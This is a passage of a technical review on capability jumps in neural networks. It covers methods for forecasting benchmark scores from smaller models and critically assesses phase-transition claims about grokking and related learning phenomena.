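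One change was abrupt even across all the runs. No network of the smallest sizes succeeded, but some runs were highly successful as soon as networks had three layers or, in the width experiments, twice the smallest width. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at well above these sizes, so an ordinary chart with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

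Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the two clusters remained, so exact match did not cause them. This contradicts the idea that continuous metrics always make jumps disappear.

Repeating a large model's training 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took the trained 500-million-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomised its final layers, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all runs scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around the level of guessing or better. At 10%, the distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001), while the loss in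 ordinary training had only one.

Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, so the models in the cluster near zero were mostly failing to answer in the required form. The jump on this test came largely from models learning to follow the format, which may have little to do with knowledge of history or law. The runs also shared most of their initial weights, so they only approximate independent training from scratch.

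In a third experiment, networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary verb. Of 80 networks with three layers, most scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks applied one rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct one. Similarly, a magnet below its critical temperature settles into one of two states, and larger magnets stay in their state more reliably. Testing this analogy would require measuring how the two peaks in the distribution of scores separate over many network sizes.

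### Changes that an average hides

Averaging can also hide abrupt changes. Many discrete skills can add up to a smooth loss curve, as in the quantisation model. Researchers can look for the separate steps by following individual examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) does this over the course of training, not across model sizes.

They first grouped examples whose losses fell at similar times. But one example may require several skills, so they developed POLCA, a method that also splits each example's loss by direction, meaning a particular way of changing all the network's weights together. POLCA selects directions in which the loss curves strongly, estimates how much movement along each one changed the loss on each example, and groups examples that improved along the same direction at similar times. In a network that learned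 three-digit addition, grouping by ordinary loss separated the digit positions, and POLCA also identified the examples that require carrying a digit.

The groups correspond to recognisable parts of addition, which is good evidence that the method finds real structure in learning. It is less clear how abrupt the learning was. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when the loss curve bends most sharply, but even a very smooth curve has such a moment. Showing that a breakthrough is sudden would also require reporting how long the change lasts compared with the rest of training. They note that researchers often call these events phase transitions only colloquially.

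### Five checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, and a researcher can stop once one of them accounts for the jump.

1. Re-score the saved answers with a continuous metric. Token edit distance works for long answers, and the probability of the correct option relative to the others works for multiple choice. The chart should mark the level that guessing would reach. If the jump becomes a gradual rise above that level, the original metric was responsible for the steepness.

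2. Add test items until a low score is distinguishable from zero. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a test needs about 3 divided by the true score, so detecting a score of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

3. Test more model sizes inside the jump, with at least three between 10% and 90%. For exact match, plot −ln E against compute on logarithmic axes. A straight line supports smooth improvement per token, and its slope gives α. A bend means that a single power law combined with exact match is not enough.

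4. Train several seeds at sizes just below, within and just above the jump, and publish every score as well as the average. If a fifth of runs succeed, 11 runs give a 91% chance of seeing at least one success. Where full training is too expensive, randomising the last layers of a trained model, as Zhao and colleagues did, is a partial substitute.

5. Measure what changes inside the network. This is the task of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise care about what one may conclude from finding information in a network, since the network may not use it. Researchers should therefore disable the suspected mechanism and check that the ability disappears. They can then measure whether the mechanism developed gradually while the score stayed flat, or formed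 as abruptly as the score rose.

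## Predicting task scores from smaller models

A laboratory that correctly forecasts a capability jump can prepare for it without knowing whether the metric or something inside the network causes it. Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to predict such a jump, so researchers have looked for ways to predict a large model's score on a particular task from smaller or weaker models.

### From loss to score

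The two-stage method first forecasts the large model's loss, then converts that loss into a score using a second curve fitted to existing models. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). Meta related training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert this loss into accuracy.

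The method assumes that two models with the same loss get the same score, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. This was nearly true of the models that Du and colleagues trained on a single mixture of text. The method also assumes that the second curve keeps its shape beyond the fitted models, and that the loss forecast is very accurate wherever that curve is steep. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + e^(10(L − 2))), where L is the loss. The score is 50% at a loss of 2.00 and 45% at 2.02, so a 1% error in the loss causes a five-point error in the score.

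The first assumption often fails when the training text changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed models that another group had trained on several collections of text. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so researchers measure every model's loss on a common validation text. When the validation text was ordinary web text, models trained on the C4 and RedPajama collections followed the same curve from loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When the validation text was program code, the C4 models scored much better even when their loss was higher. On another test, CoQA, changing the validation text reversed which collection looked better.

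Lourie and colleagues also counted how often the relation between loss and score was regular. They looked at 46 tasks and called a task predictable if its scores closely followed a formula such as

score = a × e^(cL) + b,

which is a straight line once the loss has been transformed. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this criterion, for which the paper gives no numerical cut-off. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shaped "breakthrough".

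Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by sorting curves by shape. They did not test predictions for larger models, so the figure is not the share of tasks that researchers can forecast. A different formula might predict some of the breakthroughs, and a curve that looks regular so far might bend later. Results also depend on the experimental set-up. On the test CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models' losses covered too narrow a range.

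### Probability on the wrong options

Even on a single benchmark with a fixed recipe, a steady improvement in loss can produce an erratic score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
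2. Convert this back into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Count the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

The first two steps involve only the correct option. The third brings in the wrong ones, as this hypothetical question with four options shows.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
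|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the most likely wrong option | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of each of the other two | 1% | 1% |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Share of the correct option | 40% | 36% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss is lower, but it still gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on correct answers could fail to predict this error.

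Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on 12 benchmarks and calculated how strongly each question's result correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. After the third step, only about 40% were above that level, and the final right-or-wrong scoring weakened the correlations further. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the correlations because it is calculated from the shares in the third step and so also depends on the wrong options.

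They argue that averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because the average probability on wrong options does not show whether a particular wrong option will overtake the correct one. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of each option on every question separately. This may be possible, since the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options vary by several orders of magnitude.

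The study explains why a benchmark score can't be calculated from the loss on its correct answers. It is weaker evidence that the score itself is unpredictable. Each answer is either right or wrong, so results on a single question are erratic, but chance changes partly cancel when averaged over a thousand questions. The correlations describe existing models, so only forecasting the scores of larger ones would show how hard scores still are to predict after averaging.

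### Fitting scores directly to compute

The direct method fits a formula relating the score to training compute, without using the loss. It assumes a fixed training recipe and a single smooth curve from the small models to the large one.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = aC^(−k),

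where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI fitted it to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report describes the forecast for the third-easiest group as very accurate and most of the others as nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

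This is a stronger test than a retrospective fit, but its scope is narrow. It used the average logarithm of the pass rate, whereas benchmarks usually report the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 30%. OpenAI also used only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates. It hypothesized that the formula also holds for the harder problems, but did not show this.

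The same report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a decline. The model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when the bet's outcome may suggest otherwise. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presented this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

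Krajewski and colleagues tested direct forecasts on more benchmarks, though over a much shorter distance. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the score. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. With four options, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. The formula has the same form as the one for smooth improvement per token under exact-match scoring, but Krajewski and colleagues call their claims empirical and offer no mechanism.

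They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law, which has more constants. The simpler formula's errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a coding test, the score was so low that an error of 1.5 points was about 13% of it.

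In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second. For ARC Challenge, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller runs better than the broken power law did, but it predicted the larger ones less accurately.

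These results are compatible with the 39% that Lourie and colleagues found, because Krajewski and colleagues used a single controlled recipe, a smaller set of popular benchmarks and a formula that can follow an S-shaped rise. Their results also depended on the training text. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on coding and mathematics stayed near chance. The formula fitted well on eight other benchmarks, where scores rose more than ten points above chance.

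### Scores that have not yet risen

The average error of 2.0 points comes from a fit that excluded low scores, and this exclusion matters a great deal for capability jumps. When fitting the direct formula, Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because these scores varied too much and disturbed the fit. This makes mathematical sense, since taking the logarithm of a rescaled score near zero magnifies small random differences, and a model that scores slightly below chance has a negative rescaled score, which has no logarithm.

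But if an ability has not yet appeared, every available run scores near chance, and excluding those runs leaves no data to fit. Keeping them would not help much. The table shows two curves of the same form, with α = 0.3 and α = 0.6, for a test on which guessing scores zero.

| Compute, relative to the largest existing model | Score if α = 0.3 | Score if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | less than 0.001% |
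| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 100 | 31% | 75% |

On a test of 200 questions, both curves predict about two right answers from the largest existing model and almost certainly none from the smaller one. A forecaster therefore cannot use the scores to determine which curve is correct, although one predicts three times the other's score at ten times the compute. A researcher who waits until scores are five points above chance can forecast much better, but by then the ability has started to appear.

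Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. OpenAI included only problems that every small model had solved, which has a similar effect. Both studies forecast how much an existing ability would improve, not when a missing one would appear.

### Using the scores of public models

A single family usually contains only three to five models, too few to show whether a rise is abrupt. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, solved this by combining 77 public models from 21 families. They compared the models by their scores on eight standard benchmarks rather than by training compute, because some families gain much more than others from the same compute.

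These scores rise and fall together to a large extent. A single weighted average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages for about 97%. The first measures general ability, and the other two emphasise reasoning and programming. Ruan and colleagues treat the three numbers as a model's capabilities, S, and assume that

S = θ × log C + ν

within each family, where θ and ν differ between families. They then assume that the score on a new task is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the three capabilities, with the same weights for every family. Within families, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in general ability. The model takes no account of benchmark questions that leak into training data, or of differences in efficiency between members of the same family.

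In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 models with more. The tasks included word unscrambling and questions in Persian, both of which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. With many models close together, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves, and the three capabilities predicted scores much more accurately than compute did. For two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models already scored nearly perfectly, so they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value to make the test harder.

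They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas accurately predicted the new models' scores on the four tasks they had used to study emergence, which makes it less likely that they had adjusted the method until it matched the original held-out models. Their predictions were also accurate on two benchmarks for agents that carry out tasks over many steps, but this is weaker evidence because the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

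The main limitation is that the forecaster needs the model's scores on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues could predict how well Llama 3.1 would unscramble words only after somebody had trained it and tested it on those benchmarks. Their method can estimate an untested ability of a finished model. To forecast a model that does not exist yet, one would also have to extrapolate its capabilities from compute within its family, and errors in that step would carry over into the predicted score. The weaker models used to fit the curve also often scored slightly above chance, so their scores already contained some signal about the trend.

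### Fine-tuning models that still fail

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities that small models do not yet show. They fine-tuned models, which means training finished models further on examples of a particular task. The fine-tuned models started to succeed at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in their prompts, so the ability appeared in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared at an even higher loss.

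They describe the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, and as a straight line after that:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to

E = k × (ln D)^a + c.

After fitting both formulas to the fine-tuned models, they estimate the threshold without fine-tuning by setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose a = 1 and the threshold is a loss of 2.20 with 4,000 examples and 2.10 with 500. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.88 with five examples. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 500 examples to five is more than twice the distance between the two measurements, so the choice of formula matters. The method also assumes that the larger model has a similar design and training recipe, and that its loss determines its score.

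Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training. They then compared the predicted thresholds with those of existing 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, which was their standard for success. They also left out the later versions of the small model to test how early the method works.

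| Task | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of the compute used |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

These figures count the earliest successful forecast, even though a later forecast on GSM8K narrowly failed. The researchers also compared formulas for E on the same four tasks, so these tasks are not an independent test of the formula they preferred.

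On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. The method predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because doing so would require a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

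The forecast put the threshold about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. At the rate this forecast implies, an error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to a nearly threefold error in model size, which is about as far as the successful forecasts extrapolated. The 0.1 standard is therefore lenient, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up an abrupt change inside the network or bring out an ability the network already has but does not use. A successful forecast is compatible with either explanation.

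### Which forecasts have passed a test

Only some of this work tested predictions on models that were not used in the fit, and those tests differ in how many choices the researchers could still make after seeing the results.

| Forecast | Results known when the researchers fixed the forecast? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval | No | Accurate except on the easiest problems |
| Ruan and colleagues, 20 newer models | No, but the forecast uses each model's other scores | Accurate |
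| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | Yes, though the fit did not use them | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Snell and colleagues, four thresholds | Yes, though the fit did not use them | All within 0.1 of loss |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS | No | Unchecked |

The 18 regular curves that Lourie and colleagues identified only describe existing results, and nobody has shown that they hold for larger models. The correlations in Schaeffer and colleagues' study also describe existing results, although they help explain why some forecasts fail.

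Forecasts from compute have passed held-out tests for abilities that small models already show, at up to 6.7 times the compute of the models used for fitting on a range of benchmarks and about a thousand times on part of HumanEval. For abilities that are still absent, the evidence is limited to Snell and colleagues' four retrospective tests, all at less than five times the fitted compute. A more demanding test would be to publish predicted thresholds for several missing abilities, including some that the method predicts will not appear, before training a larger model.

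## Testing for a phase transition in learning

Physicists have mathematically derived a phase transition for a few simplified networks, and these cases show what experiments on real networks should look for. A correct forecast of when an ability will appear does not show whether the network goes through a phase transition.

### Transitions that follow from a calculation

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In 1990 the physicist Géza Györgyi studied perceptrons whose weights are each +1 or −1. A "teacher" with N weights labels P random inputs, and a "student" is any such perceptron that gives those inputs the same labels. As N and P go to infinity at a fixed ratio, a typical student's error rate on new inputs stays above zero until P/N reaches about 1.245, then drops abruptly to zero.

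A simpler calculation shows where the jump comes from. Let R be the share of a student's weights that match the teacher's minus the share that do not. There are about e^(N s) students with overlap R, where

s = −[(1+R)/2] ln[(1+R)/2] − [(1−R)/2] ln[(1−R)/2].

Such a student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction g = arccos(R)/π of all inputs, so its chance of agreeing on every one of P = αN examples is (1−g)^(αN). The expected number of surviving students is therefore about

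exp{N [s + α ln(1−g)]}.

When the expression in square brackets is negative, this number shrinks towards zero as N grows. The last students to disappear, at α = 1.448, have R near 0.7 and still get a quarter of new inputs wrong. The exact threshold is lower, at 1.245, because a few unusual data sets leave a great many students remaining and inflate the average.

The training examples rule out students very close to the teacher much earlier. With 10,000 weights, a student that differs from the teacher in a single weight disagrees with it on about 0.6% of inputs. Over 12,450 examples, that is about 79 expected disagreements, so the student has almost no chance of matching the teacher on all of them. Because no nearly correct students remain, the error jumps instead of falling gradually.

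This model has everything a claim of a phase transition needs: a control parameter (α), an order parameter (the error on new inputs) and a system size (N). But it is heavily idealised. The inputs are independent random numbers, the labels contain no mistakes, and the teacher has the same form as the student. The student is also chosen at random from all those that fit the examples, rather than trained, and a real algorithm might take impossibly long to find one.

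In 2024 Hugo Cui and colleagues derived a transition for attention, the mechanism that determines which other tokens a transformer uses when it processes a given token. In their model, the best solution attends to tokens by position when there is little data and by meaning once there is enough. The model has a single attention layer with a restricted set of weights, and its inputs are random, uncorrelated tokens. The calculation finds the solution with the lowest loss in the limit where the number of examples and the length of the vector representing each token go to infinity in proportion.

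Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, derive a transition that happens during training. Their student is a matrix of weights that starts as random noise and learns to copy a teacher matrix containing a single pattern. At first, the eigenvalues that summarise the student's weights form a continuous band. As training shrinks the noise and strengthens the pattern, one eigenvalue breaks away from the band. For a learning rate η below 1, their equations put this at the step t where

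(1−η)^t = 1/(1 + σ r^(1/4)).

Here σ is the scale of the initial weights and r is the ratio of outputs to inputs. With η = 0.1 and σ = r = 1, the eigenvalue separates at the seventh step. Raising σ to 3 delays the separation to the fourteenth step. The derivation assumes infinitely large matrices, a linear network and unlimited Gaussian data, but Park and colleagues find the same general pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks and real data.

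The loss in this model shows no sign of the transition. Each step brings the student 10% closer to the teacher, so the loss falls by 19% per step both before and after the eigenvalue separates. A phase transition inside a network can therefore happen without a jump in performance.

### Grokking

Much of the experimental work on phase transitions in learning concerns grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. For example, a small network learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 50 + 60 = 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs and soon answers those correctly, but it does badly on the rest. After many more passes through the same training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rises steeply to nearly 100%.

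Interpretability research has shown that part of the change is that the network stops relying on memorised answers and represents the numbers as combinations of waves. Waves suit this task because it repeats every p numbers, where p is the number of hours on the clock. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling the weights towards zero, affects when the change happens.

### The finite-size test, step by step

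A steep rise in one network could be a crossover rather than a phase transition, so Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used finite-size scaling in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained small transformers on modular addition and varied the control parameter f, the fraction of pairs in the training set. They measured each network late in training, so their test concerns how much data the network needs to become organised. It does not directly test whether the sudden rise during training is a phase transition.

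Bi and colleagues use p, the number of hours on the clock, as the system size. They used only prime values, because a clock with a composite number of hours contains smaller clocks that might change the task. They kept the network's width at 128, arguing that changing the width, depth or number of parameters would produce a different kind of model instead of a larger version of the same system.

For the order parameter, they gave each network up to 7,600 pairs that it had not trained on and recorded the 128 numbers in its last layer before the output. They found the five directions in which these numbers varied most and calculated

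m = ln(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others).

The value of m is 2.2 when the five directions contain 90% of the variance and 6.9 when they contain 99.9%. A high value means the network has concentrated its information in a few patterns.

The next step uses a ratio that Kurt Binder introduced for magnets:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²).

The brackets denote averages, which Bi and colleagues took over 50 training runs with different random seeds. In a hot magnet, the magnetisation scatters around zero in a bell curve and U is close to 0. In a cold magnet, the magnetisation takes one of two opposite values and U is close to 2/3. At the critical temperature, the distribution narrows as the magnet grows but keeps its shape. U depends only on the shape, so it has the same value for all large magnets (0.27 in the mean-field magnet). When physicists plot U against temperature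 for several sizes, the curves cross at the transition.

The last step is to examine the fluctuations. The peak of the susceptibility keeps growing with system size at a continuous transition, but levels off at a crossover. Bi and colleagues compared a power law in p with a curve that levels off, proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. Both formulas have two constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on how closely they fit.

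They first ran the test on a broad grid of conditions, then on a finer grid around the suspected transition with larger primes.

| | Broad grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Training runs | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Fraction at which the U curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
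| AIC advantage of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The order parameter rose more steeply with f at larger primes, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size. Bi and colleagues conclude that the change behaves like a transition and is poorly described as a smooth crossover.

They could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous. A strongly negative U suggests a first-order transition, with some runs in one phase and some in the other. But the distribution of m across runs had a single peak even at the largest primes, so they found no clear sign of two phases.

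### How much the grokking test supports

The AIC results reject only one kind of crossover, in which fluctuations grow fastest at the start and more slowly afterwards. If each prime contributes one peak, the squared error of this levelling-off curve was about 2.4 times that of the power law on the broad grid and 16 times on the fine one. But the curve cannot follow an S-shaped rise, in which fluctuations grow slowly, then quickly, and finally level off. The largest prime on the fine grid is only 2.7 times the smallest, so an S-shaped curve could easily resemble a power law over that range.

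The measure of fluctuations also differs from a magnet's susceptibility, which is proportional to the variance of m multiplied by the number of spins. In a mean-field magnet at its transition, having 100 times as many spins makes the variance ten times smaller and the susceptibility ten times larger. Bi and colleagues instead multiply the variance by the number of training runs, which is 50 at every prime p, so they are testing whether the variance itself grows with p. It could grow simply because organised and disorganised networks move further apart on a logarithmic scale that has no upper limit.

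The value of U depends on where m is zero. In a magnet, m is zero by symmetry when equal numbers of spins point up and down. Here m is zero when the five strongest directions have as much variance as all the others combined, so counting a different number of directions shifts every value of m. Counting three directions led to the same conclusion as counting five, but counting ten weakened it. A network needs two directions to represent a wave of one frequency, so a network that uses five frequencies needs about ten.

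A few unusual runs can also make U strongly negative, because the formula uses fourth powers. If 10 of 50 runs had the same high value of m and the rest were near zero, U would be −0.67. The check for two phases counts a gap between groups of runs only if the groups are similar in size, so it might miss a split of 10 and 40.

Training was not equivalent at different values of p. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. With 40% of pairs in the training set, that allows about 18,000 passes through the data at p = 53 but only 325 at p = 397. Some large-p networks that looked disorganised might have grokked with more training. The network's width was also fixed, and Bi and colleagues acknowledge that it could run out of capacity at much larger p, so the behaviour seen so far might not continue. Widening the network as p grows would test whether the crossing stays in place.

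The crossing is also less precise than its three decimal places suggest. Bi and colleagues averaged only the main group of crossings, and an earlier summary of the broad grid puts the crossing for addition at 0.411 instead of 0.390. The same summary gives 0.431 for multiplication. Modulo a prime p, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo p − 1. Because the network starts with random codes for all the numbers, multiplication is the same kind of task as addition, apart from zero. The difference of 0.020 between the two tasks therefore roughly indicates the measurement error, unless it matters that p − 1 is not prime.

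Bi and colleagues did not obtain reliable critical exponents. Their estimates of 1/ν, which sets how fast the transition sharpens, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes p they compared. Their results are good evidence that the change sharpens as p increases, around a nearly constant training fraction, but do not yet establish a singularity in the infinite limit or a universality class.

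### Renormalising the neurons

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) go further and calculate exponents with a version of the renormalisation group. They trained 30 two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons each on modular addition with p = 97. They treat training time as the counterpart of temperature and weight decay as that of a magnetic field. Their order parameter is the sum of the squared weights.

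Merging neighbouring spins is easy on a lattice, but hidden neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues arranged them in a line. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts in its effect on the loss, and placed strongly interacting neurons close together. They then merged neighbours in pairs, turning 500 neurons into 250 blocks. They described the interactions before and after merging by the average strength between nearest neighbours and the average strength between next-nearest neighbours.

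They repeated this for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay and fitted a linear relation between the numbers before and after merging. The relation has two characteristic growth factors, 1.57 and −1.62. Standard formulas give five critical exponents from the base-2 logarithms of the factors' absolute values, 0.65 and 0.69. Chen and colleagues also estimated the exponents directly from the training runs.

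| Exponent | Describes | From merging neurons | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Fluctuations in the loss | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| β | Order parameter | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| γ | Fluctuations in the order parameter | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| ν | Correlation length | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| δ | Response to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

All five pairs agree to within 10%, but these matches are far from independent, because a single well-chosen number can produce nearly the same agreement. If both logarithms were 0.67, the formulas would give 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 1.49 and 2.03, all within 11% of the direct estimates.

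That number is based on little data. The fit gives most weight to networks near epoch 145 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), where average accuracy on new pairs rises fastest. The published weights give five of the 65 combinations about 97% of the total weight, and each of the two fitted equations has three constants. A convincing result would have to stay the same when the researchers give distant points more weight or merge the neurons a second time.

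The direct estimates have problems too. They assume that the transition is centred on epoch 145, which Chen and colleagues chose because grokking concerns generalisation. In a magnet, fluctuations in the order parameter peak at the transition, but here they peak at epoch 118. Chen and colleagues also fitted α, β and γ over different periods, and within each period the distance from epoch 145 varies only about threefold. Many curves look like power laws over such a short range.

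The line of neurons also fits the theory poorly. The formula for α assumes short-range interactions, but the closest 2.5% of pairs interact only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant 2.5%. The measure of size also changes, because merging shortens the line of neurons, whereas the direct estimate of ν compares networks with seven values of p and the same number of neurons. Chen and colleagues say they assume that both follow the same scaling. The relative spread in grokking times across runs falls roughly as p^(−0.71), but some narrowing would be expected even without a critical point, because larger values of p provide more examples to average over.

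Chen and colleagues present their account as an effective description, and they make the analogy specific enough to criticise. But their study doesn't confirm Bi and colleagues' result, because they examine a change over training time in networks trained on half the pairs, whereas Bi and colleagues examine networks late in training that were trained on different fractions of the pairs.

### Rival theories and another crossing

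Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel proposed in 2024 that grokking is a first-order transition. They analysed two-layer networks in a mean-field limit, where the network becomes infinitely wide but its neurons still learn new features. After the transition, some neurons have specialised in the task and others remain in their earlier state, much as ice and water can coexist. Bi and colleagues' negative values of U fit a first-order transition, but they looked for coexistence by comparing whole networks. If specialised and unspecialised neurons coexist inside every network, the distribution across runs could still have a single peak. A more direct test would examine the distribution across neurons within a network.

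Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial language in which objects have properties, and looked at when the models could handle object-property combinations they had not seen. They applied percolation, the theory of how separate clusters join into one large connected cluster, by treating each observed combination as a link between an object and a property. With n objects, k properties, and a probability q that each possible link is present, an object links to about qk properties, and each of these links to about qn other objects. A large cluster forms once q²nk exceeds 1, which takes about √(nk) links.

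With 1,000 objects and 1,000 properties, about 1,000 of the million possible links are enough. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the number of links required. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the threshold shifts when they change the structure of the data. This is stronger evidence for a mechanism than a steep curve, because the theory predicts which changes should move the threshold and by how much. The model still assumes that a transformer can generalise along chains of links, and the result comes from an artificial language.

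A crossing of loss curves can also be misleading. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and randomly switched off neurons during training and testing. More training data lowered the loss when they switched off few neurons in both stages, but raised it when they switched off few in training and many in testing. The loss curves for training sets of 10,000 to 60,000 images crossed near the boundary between these two regimes, and Pan and colleagues interpret this crossing as strong evidence of a phase transition.

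Their system size is the number of training images, D, and the loss follows a power of D whose exponent is negative on one side of the boundary and positive on the other. Suppose that this exponent changes smoothly with the share x of neurons switched off in testing:

L = B × D^(c(x − 0.6)), where B and c are constants.

At x = 0.6 the loss is B for every D, so the curves cross. They also become steeper with more data, but only in proportion to ln D, which grows by 19% between 10,000 and 60,000 images. The crossing therefore shows little more than that extra data helps on one side and hurts on the other. Pan and colleagues also fit the curves to a Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition, in which the correlation length grows faster than any power law. They call this identification a conjecture, and a sixfold range of data is narrow for testing it.

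### Claims about language models

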